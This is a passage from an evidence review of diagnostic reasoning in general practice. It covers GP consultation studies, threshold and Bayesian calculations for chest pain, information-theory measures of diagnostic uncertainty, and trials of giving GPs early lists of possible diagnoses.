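*Diagnostic strategies used in primary care* (Heneghan, Glasziou and colleagues, 2009) is based on GPs' own records of how they reached each diagnosis. A group of GPs and researchers drew up a list of strategies from the literature and their own experience. One of the GPs tried it on 100 consecutive patients with new conditions, and the group revised it. Six GPs with four to 29 years' experience then each recorded the strategies they used for 50 new patients, filling in a form at the end of every consultation. The result was a model with three stages.

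In the first stage, initiation, something prompts the GP to think of one or more diseases. The prompt was most often the presenting complaint, but it could also be a combination of findings, such as thirst in an adolescent who looks and feels unwell, which suggests type 1 diabetes. Sometimes patients suggested the diagnosis themselves, for example by saying they had tonsillitis. They were sometimes wrong, as were patients in the series who thought they had gout or a chest infection. Sometimes the GP made a spot diagnosis, recognising acne or a barking cough without needing any history.

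During refinement, the GP narrows down the possibilities. The six GPs mostly did this by checking whether the symptoms and signs fitted a pattern they remembered. The list of strategies also included a more disciplined method, the restricted rule-out. The doctor learns the most common cause of each complaint and a short list of serious causes to exclude every time, even if nothing in the patient's story suggests them. For a headache, the common causes are tension and migraine, and the serious ones include bleeding around the brain.

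A restricted rule-out uses a list to broaden the search, and a GP could go through the whole list without letting the patient say much. It was the most controversial strategy. Some GPs stopped considering plausible alternatives once they had reached a diagnosis, and others didn't know the method or avoided it.

In the last stage, final definition, fewer than half of the cases ended in a diagnosis certain enough to act on without further testing. Otherwise the GP could order tests, try a treatment and see whether it worked, wait to see how the illness developed, or leave the problem without a label. On average, the GPs used treatment or time as a test in a quarter of consultations, although Heneghan and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well this works.

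This model leaves out listening without a hypothesis. It begins with whatever triggers the GP's first idea, so a GP who had listened for a minute before having one would probably have recorded only the complaint that eventually prompted it. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues object that "presenting complaint" describes far too little of what patients reveal in the opening. They also looked for some of the refinement strategies, including restricted rule-outs, in their own recordings, but couldn't reliably identify them in GPs who hadn't learned these categories beforehand.

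The second objection is serious, because a GP who fills in a form after a consultation may fit an untidy conversation to the form's headings. Heneghan and colleagues themselves warn that the forms and the GPs' memories may have biased the results, and that GPs tended to record only the patient's main problem and may have left out second and third strategies. But the objection also applies to the Marburg study, where the coders brought their own headings to the transcripts.

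The two studies disagree, but they are useful together. The films are better evidence of what GPs ask and how long they let patients talk, while the forms tell us more about what happens after the questions stop, which the Marburg coding hardly covers.

### Dutch doctors and the word "inductive"

Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig found support for their theory in a much earlier Dutch project. In *Decision-making strategies in the general practice*, Ridderikhoff (1986) studied 68 physicians, each of whom usually saw four simulated patients, and concluded that all of them had reasoned inductively.

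By "inductive", Ridderikhoff meant that the doctors jumped from a few observations to a guess, based on the patient's resemblance to cases they remembered, and then looked briefly for confirmation. He found that they formed this hypothesis before they collected most of their information, and that it limited them to a few areas.

van Herk (1994), in *A diagnostic decision support system for general practice*, reports more of the data. The participants were 60 GPs and eight internists, who worked through 253 simulated cases. About 75% of the symptoms they obtained were directly related to a hypothesis, and they tended to forget information that wasn't. For common diseases, the GPs' diagnoses were right 47% of the time.

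Ridderikhoff also examined whether doctors move from general hypotheses to specific ones. He defined five levels, from "ill or not ill" through body systems and single organs down to a precisely described disease. Only 23% of early hypotheses were at the two most general levels and 29% were already at the most specific, whereas most would have been general if doctors worked steadily downwards. The more specific the first hypothesis was, the less widely the doctor investigated. Later hypotheses mostly stayed within the same organ system, perhaps because moving to another took more imagination.

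These doctors sound much like the ones in the American and Canadian studies of early hypotheses, yet Ridderikhoff found no case of hypothetico-deductive reasoning because he applied a stricter standard. As van Herk describes it, that standard requires doctors to try to prove the hypothesis wrong, whereas these doctors looked for signs that it was right. Most medical writers use a looser definition, in which early hypotheses guide the gathering of data, and nearly all of Ridderikhoff's doctors would meet it.

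The choice of label seems to explain another apparent contradiction. A year before Ridderikhoff's thesis, Everwijn and de Melker (1985) concluded in *De werkwijze van huisarts en specialist*, a Dutch comparison of how GPs and specialists work, that GPs are mostly guided by hypotheses, while specialists are more likely to follow a fixed algorithm. Both "inductive" and "hypothesis-driven" could describe a GP who has an early hunch and asks about it.

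Ridderikhoff's results are weak evidence for inductive foraging, but they do support Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig's worry about what happens without it, since doctors who began with a precise idea searched less widely. This is only an association, though, and a very distinctive patient story might both give the doctor a precise idea and leave less to investigate.

Ridderikhoff later studied the role of time using an actor who answered from a structured set of patient data. *Information Exchange in a Patient-Physician Encounter* (1993) reports that the time available was the main influence on how doctors gathered information, and that under time pressure they tended to look for broadly defined symptoms. Time pressure is a less flattering explanation for some of the Marburg results. A GP with ten minutes may ask general questions because they suit an enormous problem space, or because there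 isn't time for precise ones.

### Thinking of a disease without asking about it

This evidence appears to conflict with the older studies, in which doctors who said what they were thinking usually had a hypothesis within minutes. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues classified what GPs asked, and found hypothesis testing in only 39% of episodes.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate having a hypothesis from asking a question to test it. *Problem-solving by the physician* (Krol, 1980) separated the two almost completely. Eight physicians in Amsterdam watched a video of a GP seeing a woman and her 15-year-old son, and had the same information as the GP. They formed hypotheses even though they took no part in the questioning. Krol was interested in how persistently physicians stick to the hypotheses they form at first contact, so these were more than passing thoughts.

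A GP might think of a disease and never ask about it directly for several reasons. The patient may supply the relevant fact before the GP asks. One routine question may help with several hypotheses, as with diarrhoea. Or the GP may prefer to check by examining the patient or ordering a test.

GPs don't always explain what a test is for. In one pair of interviews in *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult*, a GP had checked for anaemia to exclude cancer, but the patient didn't know this, and the blood tests and X-ray didn't reassure her. Somebody watching a video of that consultation would probably have missed the hypothesis too.

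Conversely, ordering a test can look like testing a hypothesis when it isn't. *GPs' perspectives on diagnostic testing in children with persistent non-specific symptoms* reports that, in interviews, GPs said they sometimes order a test because it takes less time than explaining to the parents why the child doesn't need it. One GP used a stool test partly to reassure themselves and spare the child a blood test. Researchers who counted every test as an attempt to decide between diseases would overestimate how often GPs do this.

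The GPs in Kostopoulou's study who planned questions and tests without naming a disease may fall somewhere in between. A Marburg coder might well have called this a triggered routine, whether the GPs were thinking of cancer or just knew what to ask an older patient with a persistent cough.

This doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. Barrows and his colleagues reported that doctors in general practice chose their questions to decide between hypotheses, which is a claim about the questions themselves. Ridderikhoff's 75% points the same way. Both studies used simulated patients, and both counted more generously than Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues did. A symptom can be related to a hypothesis even if the doctor didn't ask about it for that reason. Counting generously in Marburg too gives an upper limit of 69%, which is quite close to Ridderikhoff's figure, though this may be a coincidence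 because the studies were so different.

Present evidence suggests that GPs usually let patients speak first and usually have some idea of the cause while they listen. The films are good evidence that GPs listen. Nobody has shown that they do so without thinking of possible diseases, and the older studies make it seem unlikely that they often do.

### Do the two phases fit?

The two-phase model is most accurate as a description of who controls the conversation. In most consultations, the patient led at first and the GP took over, usually within a minute.

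The two-phase model fits less well as a sequence that every diagnosis goes through. Of the 163 Marburg episodes, 128 had an open phase and 63 had hypothesis testing by questions, so between 28 and 63 episodes (17% to 39%) contained the full sequence as the coders defined it. If we treat every physical examination as a test of some hypothesis, the figure rises to at least 63%. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues were unsure whether to see examinations this way. They thought that a GP's examination usually resembles a triggered routine, with a fixed series of steps, but that the GP may also have had specific diseases in mind.

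They propose a sequence of four steps (inductive foraging, descriptive questions, triggered routines and hypothesis testing) and stress that the earlier steps often replace hypothesis testing. Descriptive questions were the most common and don't belong clearly to either phase, because the GP controls them but they concern something the patient has chosen to mention.

GPs also sometimes skip the open phase. In the Marburg episodes that began without one, the GP first tested a hypothesis from an earlier visit or from what the patient had told the receptionist. GPs often know their patients, so they may have a hypothesis before the consultation starts. In other consultations, there is little to refine. The six GPs in Heneghan and colleagues' study made a spot diagnosis in about 20% of cases and used no further strategy in 63% of those, or about one consultation in eight. A GP hardly needs an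 open search to diagnose a wart, although the patient may also have come about something else.

GPs seem to give patients less chance to describe a second complaint than the first. The 134 Marburg consultations contained 29 additional episodes, but episodes with an open phase outnumbered consultations with an open phase by only six. This suggests that GPs seldom started again with an open question when the patient raised something new. The totals don't show this directly, and in some of these episodes the patient may already have described both complaints at the start. The pattern would matter because patients may not mention their most serious problem first.

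In six consultations, the GPs later returned to inductive foraging. Bordage and colleagues had earlier proposed doing this deliberately, with the doctor alternating between asking about a specific hypothesis and attending to whatever the patient offers. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig mention this proposal with approval.

Some GPs may work in this way throughout a visit. *Beginner's mind* (Younie, 2017), a GP's essay about her experience as a cancer patient, describes research by Fairhurst and May on inductive and deductive consulting. When GPs consulted inductively, starting from what the patient wanted to say, the patient helped to formulate the problem over the course of the consultation. These GPs felt they knew their patients better and were more satisfied with their work, but this does not show that they were better at diagnosis.

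Finally, a single consultation may be too short to show both phases. If a patient has abdominal pain and diarrhoea but no alarm signs, Heneghan and colleagues say that most GPs would diagnose viral gastroenteritis and wait a week or two before considering anything else. The wait tests the GP's hypothesis, but it takes place at home. The Marburg researchers excluded planned follow-up visits for problems the GP had already identified, so they would have recorded the start of this process and missed the end. Their figures probably understate how often GPs test hypotheses over the whole course of an illness.

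Waiting works as a test only if the patient comes back when they should. In the malpractice claims examined in *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions*, GPs defended watchful waiting as a valuable diagnostic tool, provided they had arranged follow-up and told the patient about alarm signs. Some patients complained that nobody had told them when to return, and this had contributed to a late or missed diagnosis. Malpractice claims only include cases where somebody was unhappy with the result, so they don't show how often this happens.

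## Why search broadly first when serious disease is rare?

Letting a patient talk before asking about any particular disease takes time, and GPs have little of it. The main argument for doing it anyway is based on how rare each serious disease is in general practice.

Chest pain is a well-studied example. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 11 studies with about 6,500 patients in total. In the six studies it judged sound enough to guide practice, 1.5% to 3.6% of patients had acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. In an earlier review by the same group, nearly all the studies came from hospitals and emergency departments, and the median share of patients with ACS was 37%.

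DEGAM's *Brustschmerz* (2024), the chest pain guideline of the German college of general practitioners, gives these figures for general practice:

| Cause of chest pain | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Chest wall (muscles, ribs, joints) | 43–47% |
| Psychological disorders | 10–12% |
| Diseases of the airways | 10–12% |
| Stable coronary heart disease | 8–11% |
| Digestive causes | 6–9% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 2–4% |
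| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | under 0.5% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | under 0.5% |

Other complaints look similar. According to *Solving the Diagnostic Challenge*, tumours cause about 1% of the abdominal pain that GPs see.

### The threshold model

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) is the standard account of how a doctor should act on such probabilities. It defines two thresholds for each disease. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing further. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result can change what the doctor does.

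The thresholds depend on how good the test is and on what treatment does to people with and without the disease. Call the benefit of treating a sick patient B, the harm of treating a healthy one R, and the probability of disease p. If the test itself is harmless, testing is better than doing nothing when

p × sensitivity × B > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × R.

The left side is the good done to sick patients whom the test picks out, and the right side is the harm done to healthy patients whom it picks out by mistake. Solving for p gives the formula in Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds*:

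testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × R / [(1 − specificity) × R + sensitivity × B].

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the benefit is ten times the harm, the testing threshold is about 1% and the upper threshold is about 47%. If the benefit is a hundred times the harm, the testing threshold falls to about 0.1%. So a doctor should look for a deadly, treatable disease at probabilities too low to justify looking for a mild one.

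Donner-Banzhoff objects that most serious diseases in general practice start below any reasonable testing threshold. A GP who took the model literally would have to rule them out as soon as the patient stated the complaint. The model covers what to do once a disease is likely enough to test for, but not how a disease that starts at a probability of 0.3% becomes that likely.

This objection is too strong for ACS, although Donner-Banzhoff uses ACS as an example. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians short written cases and randomly varied the stated probability of disease. They asked whether the clinicians would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For ACS, the testing threshold was 3.8% among American doctors and 0.7% among Swiss doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. A starting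 probability of 2.5% lies between the two, so the typical Swiss doctor in this study would already want a test.

Dutch GPs seem to be at least as cautious. In a survey that DEGAM cites, 70% said missing fewer than 1% of ACS cases was acceptable. *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, the protocol for a Dutch trial, puts ACS at 4% to 7% of patients with chest pain and reports that GPs refer roughly 40% to 70% of these patients to hospital. Only 10% to 20% of those referred have ACS. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* explains that Dutch guidelines recommend this low threshold for referral.

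The objection is more convincing for pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection and the many other diseases that each account for a fraction of a percent. Even for these, the model provides a partial answer. A question is a kind of test, and if a "yes" leads only to another question, a false alarm does very little harm. R is then close to zero, and so is the testing threshold, so one more question about a disease with a probability of 0.3% may be well worth asking.

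However, a GP can't ask a question about every such disease. DEGAM lists more than two dozen causes or groups of causes for chest pain alone, and the patient may have come about something else as well. Inviting the patient to describe anything unusual covers many of these diseases at once. This seems to be the best form of the argument for starting broadly, and it depends as much on how many rare diseases there are as on how rare each one is.

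### How much a finding changes the probability

Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when a new finding comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In this form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

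The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. A finding with a ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio of 1 changes nothing. For example, a positive result on Rosser's blood glucose test has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 10%, or 8. In primary care, it raises the odds from 1/9 to 8/9, which is a probability of 47%, the same as before.

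For chest pain, Donner-Banzhoff starts from a 2.5% chance of ACS. The chance falls to 0.26% if the patient is a woman under 65 or a man under 55 and doesn't feel pressure or tightness in the chest. It rises to 42% with alarming findings, such as a previous diagnosis of coronary heart disease or an urgent request for a home visit.

These figures imply the following likelihood ratios:

| | Probability | Odds | Implied likelihood ratio |
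|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | 2.5% | 0.0256 | |
| After reassuring findings | 0.26% | 0.0026 | about 0.1 |
| After alarming findings | 42% | 0.724 | about 28 |

It is unclear how far to trust these figures. Donner-Banzhoff cites a German study whose main purpose was to test the Marburg Heart Score, which predicts coronary heart disease of any kind, stable or acute. The score gives one point each for age and sex, known vascular disease, pain that depends on exertion, pain that the doctor can't reproduce by pressing on the chest, and the patient's own suspicion that the heart is the cause. It doesn't include chest pressure or home visits, so the 0.26% and the 42% presumably come from another analysis of the data. The study was also small for estimating such figures. Haasenritter and colleagues list it with 856 patients, 2.6% of whom had ACS. That is about 22 people, so any estimate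 that divides them into smaller groups will be rough.

A likelihood ratio of 28 is also very high for a single answer or observation, and DEGAM warns that no single symptom or sign is enough to confirm or exclude ACS, so the 42% is safer to read as describing a combination of findings. One question would need a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% to produce both results in the table, which is more than an ordinary question could achieve. The two figures are better understood as describing patients at opposite extremes, with many others in between.

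The score's own results are less dramatic. In the DEGAM guideline, the probability of coronary heart disease is about 2.5% for patients with up to two points, 17% for those with three and 50% for those with four or five. If 11% of patients have the disease to begin with, the likelihood ratios are about 0.2, 1.7 and 8. The 2.5% matches the starting figure for ACS only by coincidence, since it is the probability of a different, broader condition after a low score.

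### Why look for what is wrong?

In Donner-Banzhoff's example, reassuring findings lower the probability of ACS by about two percentage points, while alarming ones raise it by almost 40. When a disease is rare, the doctor already expects it to be absent, so a reassuring finding lowers its probability only slightly.

The balance changes when the disease is common. Starting from the hospital figure of 37%, the same likelihood ratios would give about 6% after reassuring findings and 94% after alarming ones. Now the absence of a finding is useful too. (This is only arithmetic, because the ratios themselves may change between settings. Haasenritter and colleagues cite a comparison in which the patient's history had different accuracy in populations with much and with little heart disease.)

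Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig connect this to the work of the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who argued in 1987 that a "positive test strategy" is often sensible. A person using this strategy looks at cases where their hypothesis predicts that something will be found. Psychologists had long criticised people for looking for evidence that fits their hypothesis instead of trying to refute it. But when the thing in question is rare, such a search can be the best way to discover that the hypothesis is wrong.

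In general practice, the most likely hypothesis at the start is that the patient has no serious disease. A GP who looks for abnormal findings is therefore trying to refute that hypothesis, even though the GP may look like they are trying to confirm disease. An abnormal finding can be useful without indicating one particular disease. If a patient with an apparently harmless chest infection mentions breathlessness, the GP has reason to consider pneumonia, obstructive lung disease and heart failure. Donner-Banzhoff compares such findings to the "red flags" doctors learn to watch for, which can signal danger before anyone knows its source.

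The same habit becomes confirmation bias once the doctor has a favourite diagnosis. Suppose a GP suspects heart disease and asks whether the pain is behind the breastbone, whether the patient smokes and whether their cholesterol is high. Three "yes" answers are weaker support than they seem. According to DEGAM, pain behind the breastbone has little diagnostic value, and most individual risk factors have likelihood ratios between 1 and 2, because many people without heart disease also have them. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a probability of 10% only to 14%. To avoid the bias, the GP has to ask how common each finding would be if the suspicion were wrong, and take negative answers seriously, because they are now informative.

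Donner-Banzhoff goes too far, however, in treating negative findings as unimportant at the start. Percentage points are a poor measure of a finding's value to someone making a decision. For a doctor with a testing threshold of 0.7%, a fall in probability from 2.5% to 0.26% means the patient can go home instead of to hospital. Tenderness when the doctor presses on the chest wall can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* cites an older analysis of 28 studies that gave this tenderness a likelihood ratio of 0.23 for a heart attack, which would reduce a probability of 2.5% to about 0.6%.

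DEGAM's advice combines the two approaches. For every patient with chest pain, the GP should use the five items of the score to assess the probability of coronary heart disease, the more common dangerous disease, and should examine the heart, lungs and chest wall. But the GP should examine the legs for signs of a clot, or check the pulses in the limbs for signs of a problem with the aorta, only if something has already suggested one of these rarer diseases.

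### Measuring uncertainty

So far, the calculations have dealt with one disease at a time. Willis uses information theory, a branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication, to describe uncertainty about the whole differential diagnosis. The central quantity is entropy, measured in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th diagnosis and Σ means adding up over all of them. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With four equally likely diagnoses, it is 2 bits. In Willis's example, the doctor learns that the patient's chest pain comes on with exertion, and the probabilities become 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Entropy falls to 1.36 bits, a gain of 0.64 bits.

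Before asking a question, the doctor doesn't know what the answer will be. The expected information gain is therefore an average over the possible answers:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

This gives a rule for choosing what to ask next, and some diagnostic programs use it.

Willis also defines the information content, or surprisal, of a single finding as −log₂ of its probability, which measures how unexpected the finding is. A finding that was certain to occur carries 0 bits, while one with a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. Willis therefore regards a rare sign as more useful than a common one, even when the common one is more frightening. Fever in a child may alarm a parent, but so many harmless illnesses cause it that it does little to distinguish between them.

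When disease is rare, a finding can have high surprisal but negative information gain. At a probability of 2.5%, the entropy of whether the patient has ACS is only 0.17 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. After the alarming findings raise the probability to 42%, the entropy is 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Willis defines information gain as the entropy before minus the entropy afterwards, so by his definition the doctor has lost 0.81 bits, even though these findings are the most important thing that could have come out of the consultation.

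The example shows that a good open phase may leave a GP less certain than before. This is consistent with the expected gain never being negative, because that gain is an average over all possible answers. A doctor who judged each answer by whether it made the diagnosis clearer would undervalue the findings that ought to change the plan.

A different measure, relative entropy, captures this better. It compares the new probabilities (q) with the old ones (p):

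Σ qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ / pᵢ).

For ACS, the alarming findings score 1.27 bits and the reassuring ones 0.02, so by this measure the alarming findings shift the doctor's beliefs roughly 50 times as much.

### The disease that isn't on the list

All of these formulas require a list of diagnoses. *Solving the Diagnostic Challenge* opens with a scene from a French film in which an old country doctor introduces a younger colleague to his patients. A man comes in with headaches that started recently. The young doctor immediately asks about their location, severity and accompanying symptoms, but the answers don't make the cause clear. The old doctor noticed that the man wanted to say something at the beginning and encourages him to go on. The man then explains that the headaches began when he started a new diabetes medicine.

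Suppose the young doctor has three diagnoses in mind and considers tension headache 50% likely, migraine 30% and sinusitis 20%. (All the numbers here are invented.) She can ask whether the pain is throbbing and on one side. Of patients with migraine, 80% say yes, compared with 20% of those with sinusitis and 10% of those with tension headache. Or she can ask whether the patient has recently started a new medicine, which is true of 10% of patients with each diagnosis.

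On this list, the question about throbbing has an expected gain of 0.32 bits. The question about medicines has a gain of zero, because the chance of each answer is the same whichever of the three is correct, so a doctor choosing questions by information gain would never ask it.

Suppose the list also includes a side effect of medication, and that 90% of patients with such a side effect would report a new medicine and 20% would report one-sided, throbbing pain. The other three diagnoses keep their relative proportions.

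| Probability given to a side effect | Gain from asking about throbbing | Gain from asking about new medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (not on the list) | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.32 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 10% | 0.29 bits | 0.21 bits |

The question about medicines was worth asking from the start, but the calculation could not reflect its value while the list omitted the only diagnosis the answer could support.

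Even if the patient says that he has a new medicine, the doctor's three probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the side effect stays at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by how well that diagnosis predicts the finding, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the side effect had started at 10%, the same remark would have raised it to 50%.

More questions can even make matters worse. A "yes" to the question about throbbing would raise the probability of migraine on the short list to 73%. Entropy would fall, and the doctor would feel she was making progress, even though migraine is the wrong answer.

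Willis acknowledges that the set of possible diagnoses may be incomplete at the start, and that a new finding may reveal one the doctor hadn't considered. Adding it takes clinical knowledge, because information theory can only describe the probabilities of diagnoses already on the list.

Surprisal partly solves this problem. Suppose the patient reports that the headache comes on an hour after each tablet, which is improbable under all three diagnoses. When a finding is improbable under every diagnosis on the list, the right one may be missing. This is close to what Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig mean by pattern failure. A doctor can notice it without knowing the right diagnosis, but only if the patient gets a chance to mention the tablets.

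Another remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". This avoids a probability of zero but is hard to use in a calculation, because nobody can say how often an unspecified disease would cause one-sided headaches.

### Would a perfect memory need an open phase?

The headache example also suggests an objection to the whole argument. The young doctor's problem was considering too few diseases, but a reasoner with enough memory could start with every known disease, give each a small probability, and choose the most useful question from the beginning. Its search would be both broad and guided by hypotheses. On this view, the rarity of serious disease is a reason to consider many diseases, but not a reason to have a separate phase without hypotheses.

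This reply seems right but incomplete. Bayes' rule doesn't require an initial period without hypotheses. The questions would still tend to narrow over time, because the most useful ones change as a few diagnoses become more likely. An observer might therefore see two phases even though the reasoner followed the same rule throughout.

Besides a complete list of diseases, such a reasoner would need to know how common each disease is among the patients who come in and how often it produces each finding. Willis points out that these probabilities are often uncertain and that much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where both the patients and the diseases differ. If the probabilities were wrong, the reasoner could still ask bad questions, even with a complete list.

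Information gain may also be the wrong thing to maximise. In the table above, a side effect with a probability of 1% adds so little to the overall uncertainty that asking about new medicines gains only 0.02 bits. If the 1% were a brain haemorrhage, the formula would give the same result, since entropy doesn't measure how much harm a missed disease would do. A reasoner that cares about outcomes has to weigh the consequences, as the threshold model does with B and R. Willis likewise says that information theory doesn't determine what the doctor should do.

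Even with good probabilities and the right goal, the reasoner might well begin by letting the patient talk. A yes-or-no question can't yield more than 1 bit on average, and most yield much less. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely diseases takes about 10 bits, so it would need at least ten perfect yes-or-no questions. An open question can yield more than 1 bit because the patient can answer in many ways. How much it yields in practice depends on what patients choose to mention. The Marburg researchers counted cues but didn't measure how informative each one was.

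If Donner-Banzhoff is right that interruptions make patients passive, an early closed question makes later answers less informative, an effect that the formula for information gain leaves out. That would be a reason to listen first, no matter how many diseases the listener could keep in mind.

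## What happens when doctors settle too early, and does earlier help prevent it?

Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig describe two points where premature closure can happen, when the doctor takes over from the patient and when the doctor accepts a diagnosis. These mistakes need different remedies. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis too soon often has the facts that count against it, or could get them with one more question, so a reminder of the alternatives may be enough. But if the doctor cuts the patient off, the doctor may lack a fact that nobody will think to ask about. A reminder would have helped the young doctor in the French film only if it had mentioned side effects and so led to the right question.

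It is hard to say which mistake causes more errors, partly because medical records are a poor guide. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, mention an analysis of the notes GPs wrote after seeing actors playing patients. GPs who had worked without help mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis. Such notes would contain few of the facts the doctor heard but disregarded, and none of the facts the patient never got to mention.

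GPs are at risk of settling too early when a common disease explains some of the symptoms and nothing points clearly to a rarer one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives pulmonary embolism and autoimmune diseases as examples, because their symptoms can be subtle or nonspecific. In such cases the doctor can make both mistakes, seeing no need to hear more because the complaint sounds familiar, and then accepting the familiar diagnosis because it fits most of the answers.

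### How long patients get to speak

Most studies of the first closure have only timed it. According to *Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic*, Marvel and colleagues reported in 1999 that physicians redirected patients' opening statements after an average of 23.1 seconds. Uninterrupted patients took only about six seconds longer to finish. In 2001, Rhoades and colleagues found that the first interruption came at 12 seconds, although doctors interrupted the opening statement in only a quarter of visits.

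Letting someone finish may take more than six extra seconds, because that figure comes from comparing different patients, and those who finished undisturbed may have had less to say. The same review cites a median of six seconds for uninterrupted adults to state their main concern, which suggests that some patients finish early because they have come about one simple thing. A patient with a complicated story might need much longer.

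Doctors seldom return to the open question after they interrupt, which makes interrupting matter more. *Doctor-patient communication* reports that the physicians in Marvel's study asked for the patient's complete list of concerns in only 28% of visits, and most often redirected the patient after the first concern. Once the conversation had narrowed to one problem, they returned to complete the list only 8% of the time. The GPs in the Marburg recordings, who ended 57% of open phases by interrupting, also rarely went back.

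Patients therefore leave a lot unsaid. *Communication Tools for the Modern Doctor Bag* cites primary care research in which at least half of patients' complaints never came up in the interview, and other research in which doctor and patient disagreed about the main problem in up to half of visits. Many of the missing complaints probably had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so we can't tell from these figures how many diagnoses doctors missed as a result.

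No trial seems to have assigned doctors to listen for longer and checked whether their diagnoses improved. Research on how doctors open visits has mostly looked at other outcomes. For instance, Hood-Medland, White and colleagues (2021) say in *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* that agreeing at the start on what to discuss is associated with more efficient care and a better experience for patients. Those are good reasons to do it, but an efficient, pleasant visit can still end in a wrong diagnosis.

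The evidence on accuracy is indirect. Donner-Banzhoff and Hertwig point out that doctors in the Michigan studies who obtained more cues made more accurate diagnoses, and that in some cases doctors apparently did better when they waited for enough information before forming hypotheses. They also cite a study in which medical students and gastroenterologists thought aloud about written cases. Those who reasoned inductively were more often right.

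Neither finding shows that listening caused the better diagnoses. Doctors who know more may both collect more cues and diagnose more accurately. People also find it easier to reason from clinical findings to a diagnosis when they understand the case, so inductive reasoning may be a sign of expertise rather than its cause. Written cases also can't show whether a real patient might say less after being interrupted.

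### A list before the first question

Kostopoulou's group, whose cancer study had linked missed diagnoses to first impressions, tried to give the GP more diseases to consider without changing how much the patient said.

Diagnostic programs traditionally offered help late, after the doctor had gathered the information and typed it in. Doctors therefore had to notice that they needed help, and the program worked from information they had already selected with some hypothesis in mind. Late help can still be useful. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, doctors and students wrote down their own diagnoses before consulting Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses based on a patient's findings. After consulting it, they added at least one clinically important diagnosis that they had left out in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%).

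Kostopoulou's group tested whether timing matters by having 297 GPs in England work through nine cases online. Three patients had chest pain, three had abdominal pain and three were short of breath. Every GP first read a few facts about the patient and the reason for encounter, which is the complaint the patient opens the visit with. They then asked for whatever information they wanted, and a researcher on the phone put the answers on the screen.

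The researchers randomly divided the GPs into three groups. The control group had no help. The early support group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late support group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the diagnoses that their questions hadn't yet excluded. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

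Doctors diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without support, 69% with early support and 65% with late support. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with early support as without support (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This is about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, or roughly one in six of the errors made without support. The confidence interval for the 17 runs from 9 to 146, so the benefit could be considerable or almost nothing. There was no detectable difference between the groups in the number of questions asked or the time taken.

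Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 family doctors in Greece (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, 2015). Early support did better there, with an odds ratio of 1.67, and the combined odds ratio for the two trials was 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67). In both countries, doctors in the late support group rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the list.

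These randomised trials had consistent results and are good evidence that an early list can help. It is much less certain that an early list is better than a late one. In England, late support had an odds ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.88 to 1.37), and this interval overlaps a good deal with the one for early support. Only the early-support group differed significantly from the controls, but that is not enough to show that the two support groups differed from each other.

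A Canadian experiment that compared early with late help found no advantage in going early. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues randomly assigned people to use Isabel either early or late in the diagnostic process. Mershon's (2022) summary of the study lists 67 medical students, 62 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 61 senior doctors. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), the program led to more hypotheses and more correct diagnoses whether they used it early or late. The qualified doctors worked in internal or emergency medicine, so their results may not apply to GPs. But the study makes it harder to argue that help has to come before the first question.

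The English cases also favoured the list. In all nine, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, but the correct diagnosis was a less common one that was always on the list. For example, a patient who seemed to have irritable bowel syndrome had ovarian cancer. In ordinary general practice, the common explanation is usually right, and a GP who reads 17 possibilities before every consultation about abdominal pain might order tests for people who don't need them. The trial could hardly have detected this, because the obvious answer was wrong in every case.

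### The same idea with actors

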